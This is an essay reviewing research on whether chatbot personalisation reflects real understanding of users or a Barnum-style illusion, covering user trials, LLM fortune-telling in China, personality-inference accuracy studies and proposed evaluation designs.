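In a longer trial, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 adults in the UK talk to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*). They randomly varied whether the chatbot had access to earlier conversations, and found no effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful people thought it was.

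The researchers also varied the chatbot's manner by adjusting the model's internal activity to make it warmer and more eager for a relationship, or colder and more formal. The warmer versions scored about 10 points higher out of 100 on a measure that combined feeling connected to the chatbot, feeling understood by it and believing it was aware of one's thoughts and feelings. The effect peaked at moderate warmth. A friendly manner can thus make people feel better understood even when the chatbot has no more information about them.

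### Which chatbot has the information?

Users can also say that a chatbot is tailored to them when it isn't. In *Personalized AI Scaffolds Synergistic Multi-Turn Collaboration in Creative Work* (Kelley, De Cremer and Riedl, 2025), 331 people worked on a written marketing campaign for a fictional lab-grown meat company. They first answered questions about their psychological traits, and an AI interviewed them about their marketing experience and how they liked to work. Each person then worked with an AI assistant that had all, some or none of this information.

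About 90% of people whose assistant had information about them said it was tailored to their preferences, but so did 72.4% of those whose assistant had none. If the information didn't make anyone less likely to say this, about four-fifths of those who called a personalised assistant tailored would have said the same of the generic one.

Some users who thought the generic assistant was tailoring its replies would have been right, since it could pick up preferences during the conversation. Kelley and colleagues compared every reply with the user's profile and found signs of personalisation in 7.6% of the generic assistant's replies and 34% of the fully personalised assistant's. But the share of users who perceived tailoring differed much less between the two assistants than the amount of tailoring did.

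In this trial, a language model scored campaigns written with the fully personalised assistant 0.59 points higher on a ten-point scale. Its scores agreed fairly well with those of human experts (a correlation of 0.72). People also trusted the personalised assistant more and said it gave them more help. However, an assistant can make good use of information about someone's marketing skills in a marketing task without any insight into their private life.

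In a more demanding test, people compare several chatbots and say which one has information about them. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) went back to 530 people who, two years earlier, had rated chatbot replies and described how they wanted AI to behave. Each person talked to four models side by side without knowing which was which. The table shows how often people chose each model's first reply as their favourite. Random choice would give 25%.

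| Model | Information about the user | Chosen as favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with an adjustment for each user | The user's own past ratings | 31.8% |
| Trained on everyone's ratings together | Nothing specific to the user | 28.5% |
| Ordinary model | None | 22.0% |
| Model with a profile in its instructions | Demographics, and for some users a summary of their preferences | 17.7% |

Users also chose the reply that felt most personalised, and the four models ranked in the same order. The model that had a written description of the user seemed less personal than the ordinary model, which had none. The model adjusted to the individual ranked first, but only slightly ahead of the one trained on everyone's ratings. When people later rated how likely each model was to know their preferences, these two differed by only 1.45 points out of 100.

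The reply that felt most personalised was also the favourite in 79.4% of cases. Users may like replies because they seem personal, or call them personal because they like them. The model with the profile scored low, which suggests that the second explanation is true at least some of the time. That model wrote the shortest replies, averaging 262 characters compared with 306 for the ordinary model. Each extra 100 characters multiplied a reply's odds of being the favourite by 1.57. Once Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, users no longer chose the model with the profile significantly less often than the ordinary one.

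This seems to conflict with the DeepMind trial, in which users noticed that the chatbot had information about them. The kind of information may explain the difference. The profiles in *PRISM-X* described people's demographics and the sort of replies they liked, and there was little reason to mention either in many conversations. The DeepMind chatbots had instructions to work relevant details into their advice. A user can more easily recognise a reference to her new job than a tone chosen to suit her.

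### Personal details in support of a random opinion

A reply can contain many correct details about a user without any insight into what is right for her. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, came close to showing this in an experiment with 240 American investors. The investors ranked three unnamed drug companies as long-term investments, discussed them with an AI and then ranked them again. The researchers had assigned the AI one of the six possible rankings in advance, and it argued for that ranking whatever the investor thought.

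For half of the investors, the AI connected its arguments to their work, age, income, household and values, which they had given in a questionnaire. For a separately chosen half, it matched its writing style to their personality. The AI always had the same evidence about the companies and received the investor's first ranking and the reasons for it.

The personal details made the recommendations feel much more tailored, at 5.57 out of seven compared with 3.39 without them. With the details, 59.2% of investors changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% without, and on average they moved closer to the ranking the AI was defending. But their stated likelihood of investing in the companies shifted towards the AI's view by the same amount with or without the details.

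Yet Rahman and colleagues found no significant effect on investors' ratings of the AI's response quality, correctness, intelligence, likeability or two kinds of trust, or on their willingness to use it again. For all of these except likeability, the data suggest that any true difference was smaller than 0.4 standard deviations, although the researchers chose that limit after collecting the data. Only one of the eight perceptions they measured changed. People who received the personal details felt that the AI had influenced them more (5.20 out of seven, compared with 4.46), and their rankings suggest that it had.

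Matching the AI's style to the investor's personality had less effect. People noticed the match, but it didn't clearly change their rankings or what they thought of the AI.

The details were accurate, but they were not evidence of which company suited the investor, because the AI would have used the same facts to defend any of the six rankings. One of its suggested lines was that the investor would rather own something that lasts than make a quick profit. The AI was supposed to base such remarks on the investor's stated values, but most people choosing a long-term investment would probably accept this one.

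A chatbot could do the same for the woman in the accounts office. It could treat her four years at the firm as a reason to stay, because she has built up so much there, or as a reason to leave, because she has given it long enough. Both replies would be about her, and she might find either perceptive. To judge whether the chatbot had understood her, she would have to consider whether its advice would have changed if her situation had been different.

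### Does generic advice help anyway?

Someone who goes to a chatbot for help may not care whether it has understood her, as long as the advice works. Advice can help without feeling more personal. *Generative Experiences for Digital Mental Health Interventions* (Bhattacharjee, Liut and colleagues, 2026) tested a system called GUIDE on 237 computer science students. GUIDE asked each student about a stressful situation, then put together a short activity that might include writing, listening to a recorded message or working against a timer. The control group used an established AI exercise that helped them identify and rewrite unhelpful thoughts about their situation.

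Students rated how stressful their situation was before and after the activity, on a five-point scale. The average fell by 0.65 points with GUIDE and 0.35 with the control exercise (d = 0.39). GUIDE also scored higher for user experience, at 0.49 compared with 0.33 on a scale from −2 to 2. But students rated the two activities about equally personalised, at 3.39 out of five for GUIDE and 3.40 for the control. GUIDE scored slightly higher for understanding the student's situation (3.44 compared with 3.31), but the difference was not statistically significant.

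Both systems used what the students wrote about their own situation, so the trial did not compare a system with information to one without. GUIDE also offered a wider range of activities, so we can't tell which feature reduced stress. The trial does show that one activity can help more than another without seeming more personal. One student got a breathing exercise before writing a plan and appreciated it, although it did not seem tailored. Breathing exercises are generic in the same way as advice to line up another job before resigning, and can be useful for the same reason.

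Health education offers a clearer comparison, because a printed leaflet can't ask its reader anything. Rahman and colleagues cite a review of 57 studies of printed health materials, which found that tailoring them to the reader's demographics, behaviour and psychology made them better at changing health behaviour. Unlike the benefits of placebo tailoring, this benefit comes from information about the reader. But an average advantage doesn't mean that tailoring helps every reader. Someone who eats no fruit can benefit from a standard leaflet that recommends eating more, because the advice fits her even if nobody knew it would, and a tailored leaflet might have told her the same thing.

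Untailored leaflets and generic chatbot advice will both fail people whose circumstances are unusual. If the woman's manager is also her brother-in-law, the usual advice to raise the matter with him could go badly wrong. A user who believes the chatbot has understood her may not consider whether its advice fits her situation.

People act on what chatbots tell them. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 people in the UK talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. For half of those who discussed a problem, the model also had their demographic details, survey responses and answers to questions about the problem.

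Two to three weeks later, 77.7% of the people whose chatbot had this information said they had followed its advice, compared with 73.6% of those whose chatbot did not. The information was also associated with slightly better well-being at follow-up. It made some difference, but most people followed the advice without it. First-day advice uptake in the DeepMind trial showed the opposite effect. The results may differ because Luettgau and colleagues asked what people had done, not what they intended to do, and because some of their information was about the problem itself.

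People who followed the advice also reported a greater improvement in well-being than people who didn't, and this was true of advice about hobbies as well as personal problems. The difference doesn't show that the advice was good, because people who act on advice may have been readier to change something in their lives. Overall, people who discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than the hobby group straight after the conversation, and no better than them at follow-up.

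The trial by Luettgau and colleagues gives only limited support to the view that generic advice is good enough. The chatbot without background information was nearly as influential as the one with it, but neither improved well-being more than a chat about hobbies. The trial also doesn't show that the advice was useless, since people might benefit in ways that questionnaires about mood and well-being don't capture. For example, someone who sees a doctor about a lump may benefit from the visit but feel worse for several weeks.

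### What a null result can mean

When users rate a chatbot with information about them no higher than one without it, the information may not have helped the chatbot understand them any better. We therefore can't conclude from the ratings alone that users are unable to recognise real understanding.

One reason is that a model may receive information without using it much. In the marketing trial, about two-thirds of the fully personalised assistant's replies showed no sign of the user's profile, and personalisation became less common after the first three turns or so. Researchers can check for this by reading the transcripts or having another model score them. Rahman and colleagues made this check and found that their AI used the personal details heavily, so weak use can't explain why investors did not think more highly of it.

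The information may also be irrelevant. A personality score or a list of hobbies is unlikely to explain why someone's sister has stopped calling. The trials by Kelley and colleagues and by Luettgau and colleagues, which found some benefit, both supplied information closely related to the task or problem.

Current models can give sensible advice about common problems even without the information, so adding it may improve their replies little. Readers may also fill the gaps themselves, as Hyman's clients did. Either explanation would lead to equal ratings, so we can't tell from the ratings which one is responsible.

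The results may also depend on which questions researchers asked. Investors in the stock experiment rated the AI's replies 5.92 out of seven for quality when it had no personal details about them, which left little room for a higher score. Broad questions may also miss differences that narrower ones pick up. In both the DeepMind trial and the stock experiment, people noticed tailoring when researchers asked about it, but their general opinion of the AI hardly changed. Greene's students likewise said that a Barnum sketch was not unique to them when he asked them directly.

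Even similar questions can give different results. Students gave GUIDE and its control exercise almost the same score for whether the activity felt personalised to their situation, but they scored GUIDE higher (3.70 versus 3.43) for whether the activity reflected what they had shared in a relevant way. The second difference was only just significant, and it was one of several that Bhattacharjee and colleagues explored, so it may be due to chance.

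Answers to a question can also depend on something it wasn't meant to measure. In the four-week trial, the chatbot's warmth affected the measure of perceived understanding.

Finally, the conversation itself may supply most of the information that matters. After 15 minutes of discussing a difficult relationship, a user has probably told the chatbot more about the problem than a long survey could. Equal ratings might then mean that both chatbots understood her equally well, or that neither did and both repeated what she said in a friendly way. To find out, researchers would have to remove the conversation as well as the background information. None of these trials included a chatbot that saw only a phrase such as "unhappy at work", which would be much closer to Forer's sketch.

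## What chatbots tell users about themselves, and whether it is true

In October 2024, a prompt spread on social media that asked ChatGPT to look back on all its interactions with the user and tell them one thing they might not know about themselves. The answers seemed to offer deep insight. Willison (2024) tried the prompt and argued, in *ChatGPT will happily write you a thinly disguised horoscope*, that the answers worked the way horoscopes do.

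At the time, ChatGPT had only three sources of information about a user: the current conversation, any custom instructions, and short notes saved from earlier conversations. The software added these notes to the start of each new conversation, out of the user's sight. The model therefore had no access to anyone's full chat history. Willison usually kept the notes switched off, and the few he had recorded little more than that he was a Python programmer with a Mac who gave talks, did consulting and worked on some open-source projects.

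ChatGPT told him that he blended efficiency with creativity, perhaps without fully recognising it, and had a natural ability to make tools that were "technically robust and unexpectedly resourceful". The reply also named two of his projects, but these names were repeated from what he had told it. The rest was praise that would suit most programmers who build things in their spare time. Saying that he might not recognise this quality also makes the claim hard to reject, because it still seems to fit if he doesn't see the quality in himself.

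When Willison compared the reply with the notes, he concluded that its apparent insight was an illusion. He accepted that someone with more notes, and more personal ones, might get an answer better grounded in their personality. Since April 2025, ChatGPT has also been able to draw on a user's past conversations, which weakens the objection that it has little information about the user.

### Fortune-telling with language models

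Many people in China ask chatbots to tell their fortune. They typically tell the model to act as a master of Bazi, a traditional system based on the year, month, day and hour of a person's birth. They often add their sex, birthplace and current home. A cold reader starts from a person's age and something of their circumstances, and these details reveal both, though they reveal nothing about fate.

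Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Fortunetelling with Large Language Models in China*, classified 1,045 posts about fortune-telling with these models from the social media platforms Xiaohongshu and Weibo, and interviewed 20 users. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Divination by Prompt*, collected 232 posts and 23,340 comments from Xiaohongshu about divination with the Chinese model DeepSeek, and interviewed 26 users and six professional diviners. Some posts may appear in both studies.

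Much of the readings' fit came from how users interpreted them. One of Lin and colleagues' interviewees read that she should pay attention to her kidneys, and took this as advice not to stay up so late. Another, who was miserable at work, read in the model's response that the feeling came from a longing for freedom that reality constrained, and that she could treat work as an "observation game". She found this helpful and felt less drained by office politics afterwards, though the explanation would suit almost any unhappy employee.

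A lawyer told Li and colleagues that DeepSeek's tarot readings were incredibly accurate. Her boyfriend, who lived abroad and didn't know the local traffic rules well, would draw cards after driving and ask whether he had been caught breaking any. Sometimes DeepSeek said he was fine, sometimes that the police had probably spotted him but were too lazy to write a ticket, and sometimes that he would definitely get one. The first two answers mean no ticket, and most drives end without one, so DeepSeek could be right most of the time even if the cards had no predictive value.

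Of the 20 people Lin and colleagues interviewed, seven found the readings vague, and 17 noticed that the readings tended to be what they wanted to hear. A common pattern was a setback followed by a promise that things would soon improve, which fits both good times and bad. Two interviewees welcomed this because it gave them hope, while two others would have trusted a more neutral tone more.

Lin and colleagues also measured whether a reading changed people's confidence about the future. Seventeen interviewees each chose a question, such as whether a journal would accept their paper, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100 before and after the model's answer. Their ratings changed by an average of 9.53 points, counting increases and decreases alike. The individual ratings show that this average includes five people whose ratings stayed the same, although Lin and colleagues describe it as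 the average among people whose ratings changed. Two of those five had started at 100 and couldn't go higher. Eleven people became more confident and one, who hoped to lose weight, became less confident, for an average net increase of about 7 points.

We would expect this pattern if the model mostly gave good news. But the study had no control group, so the rise could also have come from talking about the question for a while, or from guessing what the interviewers hoped to see. Lin and colleagues suggest that the readings can "calibrate" people's certainty. To show that, they would have needed to check what happened later, such as whether the journal accepted the paper.

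The readings seldom changed what people decided to do. One woman was thinking of leaving her job but was worried about it, and she stayed after reading that she shouldn't quit in 2025. Another was already inclined to stay in her department and felt more comfortable about it when the model's reading supported that choice.

### Why shared readings look more accurate than they are

Of the comments that Li and colleagues collected, 42.8% expressed belief in DeepSeek's readings, 17.8% expressed disbelief, and the rest were neutral or unclear. About seven in ten comments with a clear opinion therefore expressed belief. A language model classified the comments, and it agreed moderately well with human coders on a sample. In Lin and colleagues' posts, 61% were positive about the practice and 6% negative, but more posts doubted the readings' credibility (36%) than trusted them (28%).

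We can't tell from figures like these how often the readings are right, because people are more likely to post about a strikingly accurate reading than a wrong one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people ask a chatbot whether they will get a job, and it is right for 300 of them. If 20% of those 300 people post about it and 2% of the other 700 do, there will be 60 posts about correct predictions and 14 about wrong ones. The chatbot will be right in 81% of the posts, although it was right for only 30% of the people who asked.

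Other factors also skew these discussions toward favourable accounts of DeepSeek's readings. People who think divination is nonsense rarely join in. Xiaohongshu promotes posts that get a strong reaction, and Lin and colleagues took the top 200 results for each search there, so their sample probably favours popular posts too. When a reading fails, users often blame the prompt and try another. Professional diviners create some bias the other way by posting complaints about DeepSeek to attract customers.

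One commenter was amazed that the model's reading included their change of school in fourth grade, and wondered whether it could really be "just" big data. Another complained that their reading described a move for school in a year when they had already graduated. Moving for school is a reasonable guess about a young person's past, and if enough people read such a guess, it will amaze some of them. A reader can also remember the accurate guesses in a single reading and forget the others.

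Some users tested the model more carefully by asking the same question twice. Several got different answers, and one got the opposite of the first answer, so at least one of those two readings must have been wrong. Consistent answers are harder to interpret, because a statement that suits everyone will come up whichever model the user asks. One user trusted a forecast because DeepSeek and two other models roughly agreed on the big picture, but they may have agreed only because the forecast was generic.

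### How accurate models' inferences are

Unlike a birth date, a diary can reveal a lot about someone's character. To measure how much of this a model detects, researchers ask it to score people on certain traits and compare its scores with their own questionnaire answers. Most use the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

As with the digital twins that answered surveys, correlations are more informative than average accuracy, because a model can get high average accuracy by guessing what most people are like. If the correlation is 0.4 and we pick two people at random, the model will put them in the same order as the questionnaire about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. At 0.7, the figure is about 75%.

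The results for social media posts are modest. In *Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users* (Peters and Matz, 2024), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored 1,000 people from their last 200 Facebook updates, and the average correlation was 0.29. *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models* tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on two years of Facebook activity. Averaging over both models and both years gave the best correlations, which ranged from 0.18 for neuroticism to 0.31 for openness, even after a correction for errors in the questionnaire.

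Models are also poor at recognising when they have too little information. In *On the emergent capabilities of ChatGPT 4 to estimate personality traits*, Piastra and Catellani (2025) asked the model how confident it was in each personality score, and its confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy. A chatbot's confident tone is therefore not a reliable sign that it has good grounds for what it says.

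Spoken diaries have given better results. Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, gave seven models recordings of people's passing thoughts or short video diaries. They report that the models' scores agreed with people's own at least as well as other people's judgements usually do. *Say what’s on your mind*, the University of Michigan's press release about this research, begins by suggesting that AI may understand you better than your close family and friends, but later says that the researchers did not test the models against friends or family. They compared the models' results with agreement rates from earlier studies of other people.

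Several of the same researchers then looked at psychological problems. In *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues (2026) had six models score 108 adults based on what they said about the most significant event of their day. Each person talked for about a minute a day for around two weeks, producing roughly 1,800 words. The models' average scores had a correlation of 0.42 with people's own daily ratings, with the highest correlation (0.61) for the tendency to feel distressed. The models also tracked people's day-to-day ups and downs, though less well (0.28).

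Ringwald and colleagues point out that friends, relatives and clinicians agree with people's self-reports to about the same extent, with correlations of 0.43 to 0.45. But the diaries and the daily ratings covered the same days. When they used a questionnaire from the start of the study instead, the average correlation fell to 0.28. This may be the fairer comparison, because friends and relatives usually judge what someone is like in general.

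In *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) got much worse results from much longer texts. They asked GPT-5 mini to score 518 people on the Big Five from interviews averaging nearly 3,000 words. Its scores' correlations with a ten-item questionnaire ranged from −0.09 to 0.16. The group's earlier *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) also found weak results with three other models.

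GPT-5 mini estimated personality traits less accurately than if it had given everyone the average score. On a scale from 1 to 5, its estimates of conscientiousness and agreeableness were off by more than 1.4 points on average. Giving everyone the sample's average would have led to average errors of at most 1.30 and 1.13, the standard deviations of the two traits. The model's average error for openness was smaller, below 0.7, but people differed so little in openness that giving everyone the average would have led to an average error of at most 0.63. The correlation between the model's openness estimates and people's scores was about zero.

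Zhu and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 mini on the interviews and questionnaire scores of four-fifths of the participants. For the remaining fifth, the correlations between its predictions and the questionnaire scores reached 0.72 for conscientiousness and 0.63 for agreeableness, so the interviews contained information that GPT-5 mini had not used.

That information may not have been very specific to each person. The participants included firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis, people recovering from injuries and first-year students, and each group answered different questions. A trained model could identify a firefighter from the first few lines and predict a typical firefighter's scores. If the groups' average scores differed enough, this alone would produce a high correlation. Correlations within each group would show whether the model could also distinguish between people in the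 same group.

| Study | What the model read | Compared with | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters and Matz | Facebook updates | Questionnaire | 0.29 on average |
| *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models* | Facebook activity | Questionnaire | 0.18 to 0.31 |
| Ringwald and colleagues | Spoken diaries | Daily self-ratings | 0.32 to 0.61 |
| Ringwald and colleagues | Spoken diaries | Earlier questionnaire | 0.28 on average |
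| Zhu and colleagues, untrained model | Interviews | Questionnaire | −0.09 to 0.16 |
| Zhu and colleagues, trained model | Interviews | Questionnaire | −0.14 to 0.72 |

Zhu and colleagues suggest that untrained models may do better with diaries because people choose what to write about. If so, the same may be true of chatbot conversations, where users also choose the topics. The results for untrained models are the relevant ones here because nobody has trained an ordinary chatbot on its users' questionnaire scores. These models' estimates of a person's traits range from no better than chance to about as accurate as an acquaintance's might be.

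### Do users notice when the model is right?

Very few studies have collected both users' ratings of a model's accuracy and an independent measure of it. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (Matšenas, Lello and colleagues, 2026) came closest. Thirty-three people, mostly young and educated, had 20 short chats with Gemini 2.5 Flash on topics such as where they would like to travel and how they had handled a recent mistake. A separate model scored each person on the Big Five from the transcripts. The participants also filled in a 50-item questionnaire, then rated the accuracy of each score from both methods.

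Correlations between the chat scores and the questionnaire ranged from 0.38 for agreeableness to 0.58 for extraversion. The sample was small, so these are rough estimates, and the true correlation for agreeableness could be anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.64.

Participants rated the accuracy of both the questionnaire and the chat at about 4 out of 5 for every trait. For agreeableness and extraversion, the two methods gave significantly different average scores, yet participants did not rate either method as clearly more accurate. They may have thought both scores were close enough. But people who found the questionnaire accurate also tended to find the chat accurate, which suggests that some people are more willing to accept whatever score they see.

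A rating of 4 out of 5 is also hard to interpret without a comparison. It converts to 75 on a scale from 0 to 100, where Forer's sketch got 85 and French and colleagues' version of it got 67. Matšenas and colleagues did not also show people a stranger's scores, so we don't know whether a wrong profile would have rated lower than 4.

Matšenas and colleagues do not report the most useful figure, the correlation between how close a chat score was to the questionnaire and how accurate the person thought it was. Quan and colleagues' two-week trial provides something similar for emotions. In that trial, the correlations between the agent's errors and users' sense of being understood were close to zero. One small trial can't settle the question, especially since judging a number for extraversion is easier than judging a whole conversation. But there is no good evidence yet that users feel better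 understood when a chatbot's inferences about them are more accurate.

### What a questionnaire can't confirm

Comparing a chatbot's descriptions with users' questionnaire answers can reveal whether it tells everyone the same thing, which users' approval can't. But the answers still come from the users, so if people are wrong about themselves, a chatbot whose descriptions match their answers will be wrong too.

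The instructions in the diary studies make this problem worse. Wright and colleagues asked the models to answer personality questions as each person would, and Ringwald and colleagues told the models to respond as if they were the participant. A model that does this well can predict what people would say about themselves. If a chatbot told people these predictions, they would probably find them very accurate but learn nothing new.

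The users who tried the October 2024 prompt wanted to learn something true about themselves that they didn't already know. Questionnaires they fill out themselves can't confirm such a claim, because if they didn't know it was true, they would have answered as if it were false. Someone else has to check it, or researchers have to compare it with what the person does.

Ringwald and colleagues did have an outside check of this kind, since trainee psychologists had interviewed the participants at the start. The models' ratings of distress correlated at 0.54 with the interviewers' ratings. The correlations were 0.28 for detachment, 0.32 for lack of self-control, and below 0.15 for both antagonism towards others and excessive rigidity. People's own daily ratings did no better on those last two.

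One result suggests that the models' ratings reflected something people hadn't reported. People the models rated as more rigid tended to have more symptoms of depression and anxiety in the interviews (a correlation of 0.30), while people's own ratings of their rigidity were unrelated to anything the interviewers measured. This is one result among dozens of correlations, so it needs repeating. The interviewers also relied largely on what people chose to tell them.

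Even a good outside check on traits covers only part of what chatbots say. The models in these studies gave scores to researchers, so tact wasn't needed, but a chatbot talking to a user may leave out the unflattering ones. Many of the claims that impress users also aren't about traits. No questionnaire covers whether Priya was the one person in the accounts office whose opinion of the woman's work mattered to her. The woman is the best judge of that, but a friend who had heard her talk about the office might have a useful opinion. Events could also test the claim. If the chatbot was right, she should feel better when a colleague she respects takes an interest in her work, even if her manager never admits whose report it was.

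## Judges who see the reply with the right context, the wrong one or none

The woman in the accounts office can't set aside her own situation to judge whether the reply would seem just as perceptive next to someone else's. Researchers can instead show the reply to outside judges, giving some of them her situation and others that of a different unhappy employee. Since the wording is identical, a higher score with her situation means that the reply fits her better than it fits the other employee, unless the difference is due to chance.

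### How the comparison works

Researchers can run this blinded-context comparison in four steps:

1. They collect messages from many users with the same kind of problem, a chatbot's reply to each message, and a short account of each user's situation.
2. They pair each reply with its own user's situation, with another user's situation and with no situation at all.
3. Judges score how much understanding of the user each reply shows, without knowing that some of the pairings are false.
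4. The researchers average the scores for each kind of pairing and compare the averages.

Each situation should serve equally often as the true one and the false one, so that an unusually moving story raises both averages. A human judge should see each reply only once, because anyone who saw it with two different situations would guess the purpose. Each judge should also get a mix of pairings, so that a strict judge lowers all three averages alike. A language model can score all three versions of a reply in separate conversations, since nothing carries over between them.

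Suppose, with invented numbers, that judges rate replies 8.0 out of ten on average when they see the user's true situation, 7.4 when they see another user's and believe it is the right one, and 7.2 when they see none. Only 0.6 points of the 8.0 then depend on whose situation it is. The 0.2 between 7.4 and 7.2 is what a reply gains from appearing beside any account of a miserable job, perhaps because a remark about being worn down then makes more sense. Researchers who left out the false pairing would compare 8.0 with 7.2 and wrongly attribute the whole 0.8 difference to knowledge of the user.

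Some judges give any competent reply at least a seven, which leaves little room for a gap, so the 0.6 gap doesn't mean that 7.5% (0.6/8.0) of the perceived insight is real. To interpret the 0.6, researchers need to know what gap a truly specific reply would produce. They could estimate this by including replies from friends who know the users well. If the friends' replies had a gap of 2.5, the chatbot's would be about a quarter as large.

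The 0.6-point gap could also be due to chance. If the gap varies between replies with a standard deviation of 2 points, 100 replies give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2 to 1.0. With 25 replies, the interval would be about −0.2 to 1.4, which includes zero.

Google used a related method in 2020, when it had people rate whether each remark by its Meena chatbot made sense in the conversation and, if so, whether it was specific to that conversation. If someone says they love tennis, "That's nice" makes sense but isn't specific, because it would suit dozens of other remarks. But the raters judged specificity by reading the remark in its original conversation, without trying it in another.

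The version with no context resembles a check that researchers have used on tests of reasoning. In one such test, a program reads two sentences and decides whether the first, called the premise, implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In 2018, Gururangan and colleagues showed that a program could get about two-thirds of the answers right without seeing the premise, twice as many as by guessing. A good score on the full test was therefore weak evidence that a program had compared the two sentences. Other researchers have run similar checks on tests about pictures or passages of text by withholding the question.

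### Does the judge use the context?

If the scores are the same with the true and false situations, the replies may be generic, or the judge may be ignoring the situations. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested whether 13 language models used the context they received. The models judged whether requests to a chatbot were safe, and 194 of the requests contained slang or references too recent for most of the models to know. The models judged each request with no explanation, with the right explanation, or with one for a different request.

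The right explanation improved a combined measure of accuracy by about 10%, and the wrong one made no notable difference, so the models used context that filled a gap in their knowledge. But when Alloula and colleagues told them to apply an unusual definition of safety, they mostly kept to the one they had learned in training. A model with a fixed idea of what a supportive reply looks like might likewise give such a reply an eight whatever the situation. The explanations were also about words rather than people's lives. A model can judge slang well while ignoring an irrelevant explanation, but to judge understanding it has to notice when the reply doesn't fit the situation.

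Information about a user can greatly change a model's judgement. In *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025), three chatbots answered questions about health and money that contained no details about the person asking. A judge model scored the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, first for a generic user and then for a particular user whose profile it had read. The average score fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for users in very vulnerable circumstances, but stayed the same or rose slightly for the least vulnerable.

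Kempermann and colleagues did not have judges score replies alongside the wrong user's profile, but their experiment shows why that comparison is useful. The chatbots knew nothing about the users, so their answers could have fitted one vulnerable user better than another only by luck. With a different vulnerable user's profile, the score would probably have been about 3 again. Context can therefore change a score by two points even when the chatbot knows nothing about the user.

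### Matching replies to situations

Judges can also read one reply and four situations on the same topic, then pick the situation the reply was written for. Carlson's astrologers had a similar task. Guessing would be right 25% of the time, so if judges are right 40% of the time, they probably recognise the situation in about 20% of cases and guess in the rest.

Asking judges to match replies to situations avoids the problem of judges who rate everything a seven. It also gives no advantage to warm or well-written replies, because those qualities don't help a judge identify the right situation. But a single repeated detail, such as the woman's four years in the office, can be enough for a judge to identify it, just as it would be for her. A high hit rate therefore shows that a reply contains some clue about its user, though possibly a very small one.

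### Changing one fact

Researchers can instead change one decisive fact in the user's message and check whether the advice changes correctly. For example, advice to resign soon might be sensible if the woman adds that another firm has offered her a job, but it could be disastrous if she adds that her right to stay in the country depends on her present one.

The researchers should decide, before seeing any replies, which facts ought to matter and how, perhaps with help from an employment adviser. They should also change something that ought not to matter, such as Priya's name, and collect several replies to each version, because a model's replies to the same message vary. If the advice changes in 70% of cases with the residence permit and 10% with the new name, most of the changes seen with the permit are responses to it.

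This test would catch an AI like the one that used investors' personal details to defend a random ranking of companies. It works only if researchers look at the advice rather than the wording, because mentioning the new fact changes the wording even if the advice stays the same.

*Implicit Personalization in Language Models* (Jin, Heil and colleagues, 2024) sets out a general method for such paired messages. The two messages ask the same thing but imply different users. For example, someone who asks what "color" a football is probably means the brown American kind, while someone who writes "colour" probably means the black and white one. Jin and colleagues test whether an average difference between the replies could be due to chance by randomly reversing the signs of the pairs' differences thousands of times and counting how often the new average is at least as large as the original.

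The researchers also give examples of changes that would be harmful. A model might give worse help to someone whose writing suggests a poor background, or tell people who believe a false claim that it is true. Both replies depend on the user without showing any understanding of what the user needs, so the researchers have to specify the correct change and not just look for a difference.

Testing a model with single messages and no user history may also miss how the chatbot behaves in people's own accounts. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, had 800 users of ChatGPT and Gemini paste the same questions into their accounts. When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla 93% of the time without user history, but only 35% of the time in people's accounts. Some of the difference may come from the chatbot makers' settings for their chat products.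 The greater variety also doesn't show that the recommendations suited the people who got them.

### Adding text that isn't about the user

A prompt with information about the user is longer than one without it, and the length alone might change the reply. To separate the two effects, researchers can add neutral text unrelated to the user to the shorter prompt.

In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, a study of sycophancy, Kelley and Riedl (2026) had a model argue for a position in a debate, such as support for biofuel. A simulated user then strongly agreed or disagreed, and the model responded twice, once when given extra text about the user and once without it. A second model judged which response was more open to the user's opinion. If the extra text had no effect, the judge would choose each response half the time.

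| Text added to the prompt | More open when the user agreed | More open when the user disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral text | 46.4% | 50.0% |
| Demographics only | 74.3% | 83.5% |
| Profile in the third person | 67.6% | 82.5% |
| Profile in the first person | 78.5% | 84.5% |

Neutral text had no significant effect, while every kind of personal information made the model more open, so length did not explain the change, at least for this model. Kelley and Riedl ran the neutral-text control on only one of their nine models and used a language model to judge openness.

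The experiment can't show whether the responses fitted the user, because the users' profiles were random. Kelley and Riedl generated 500 profiles from arbitrary combinations of age, education, personality and other traits, then assigned them to messages at random. They did the same with real requests for advice from Reddit. On those requests, the personalised reply accepted the user's view of the problem more readily than the other reply in only 26.8% of comparisons. The models often challenged that view by offering a diagnosis based on the user's traits.

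Kelley and Riedl regard this as a benefit of personalisation, since an adviser should be willing to question how someone sees a problem. But the traits did not come from the person who wrote the request, so the replies attributed a real person's problem to an imaginary person's character. A reader who saw only the profile and the reply could easily mistake the diagnosis for insight.

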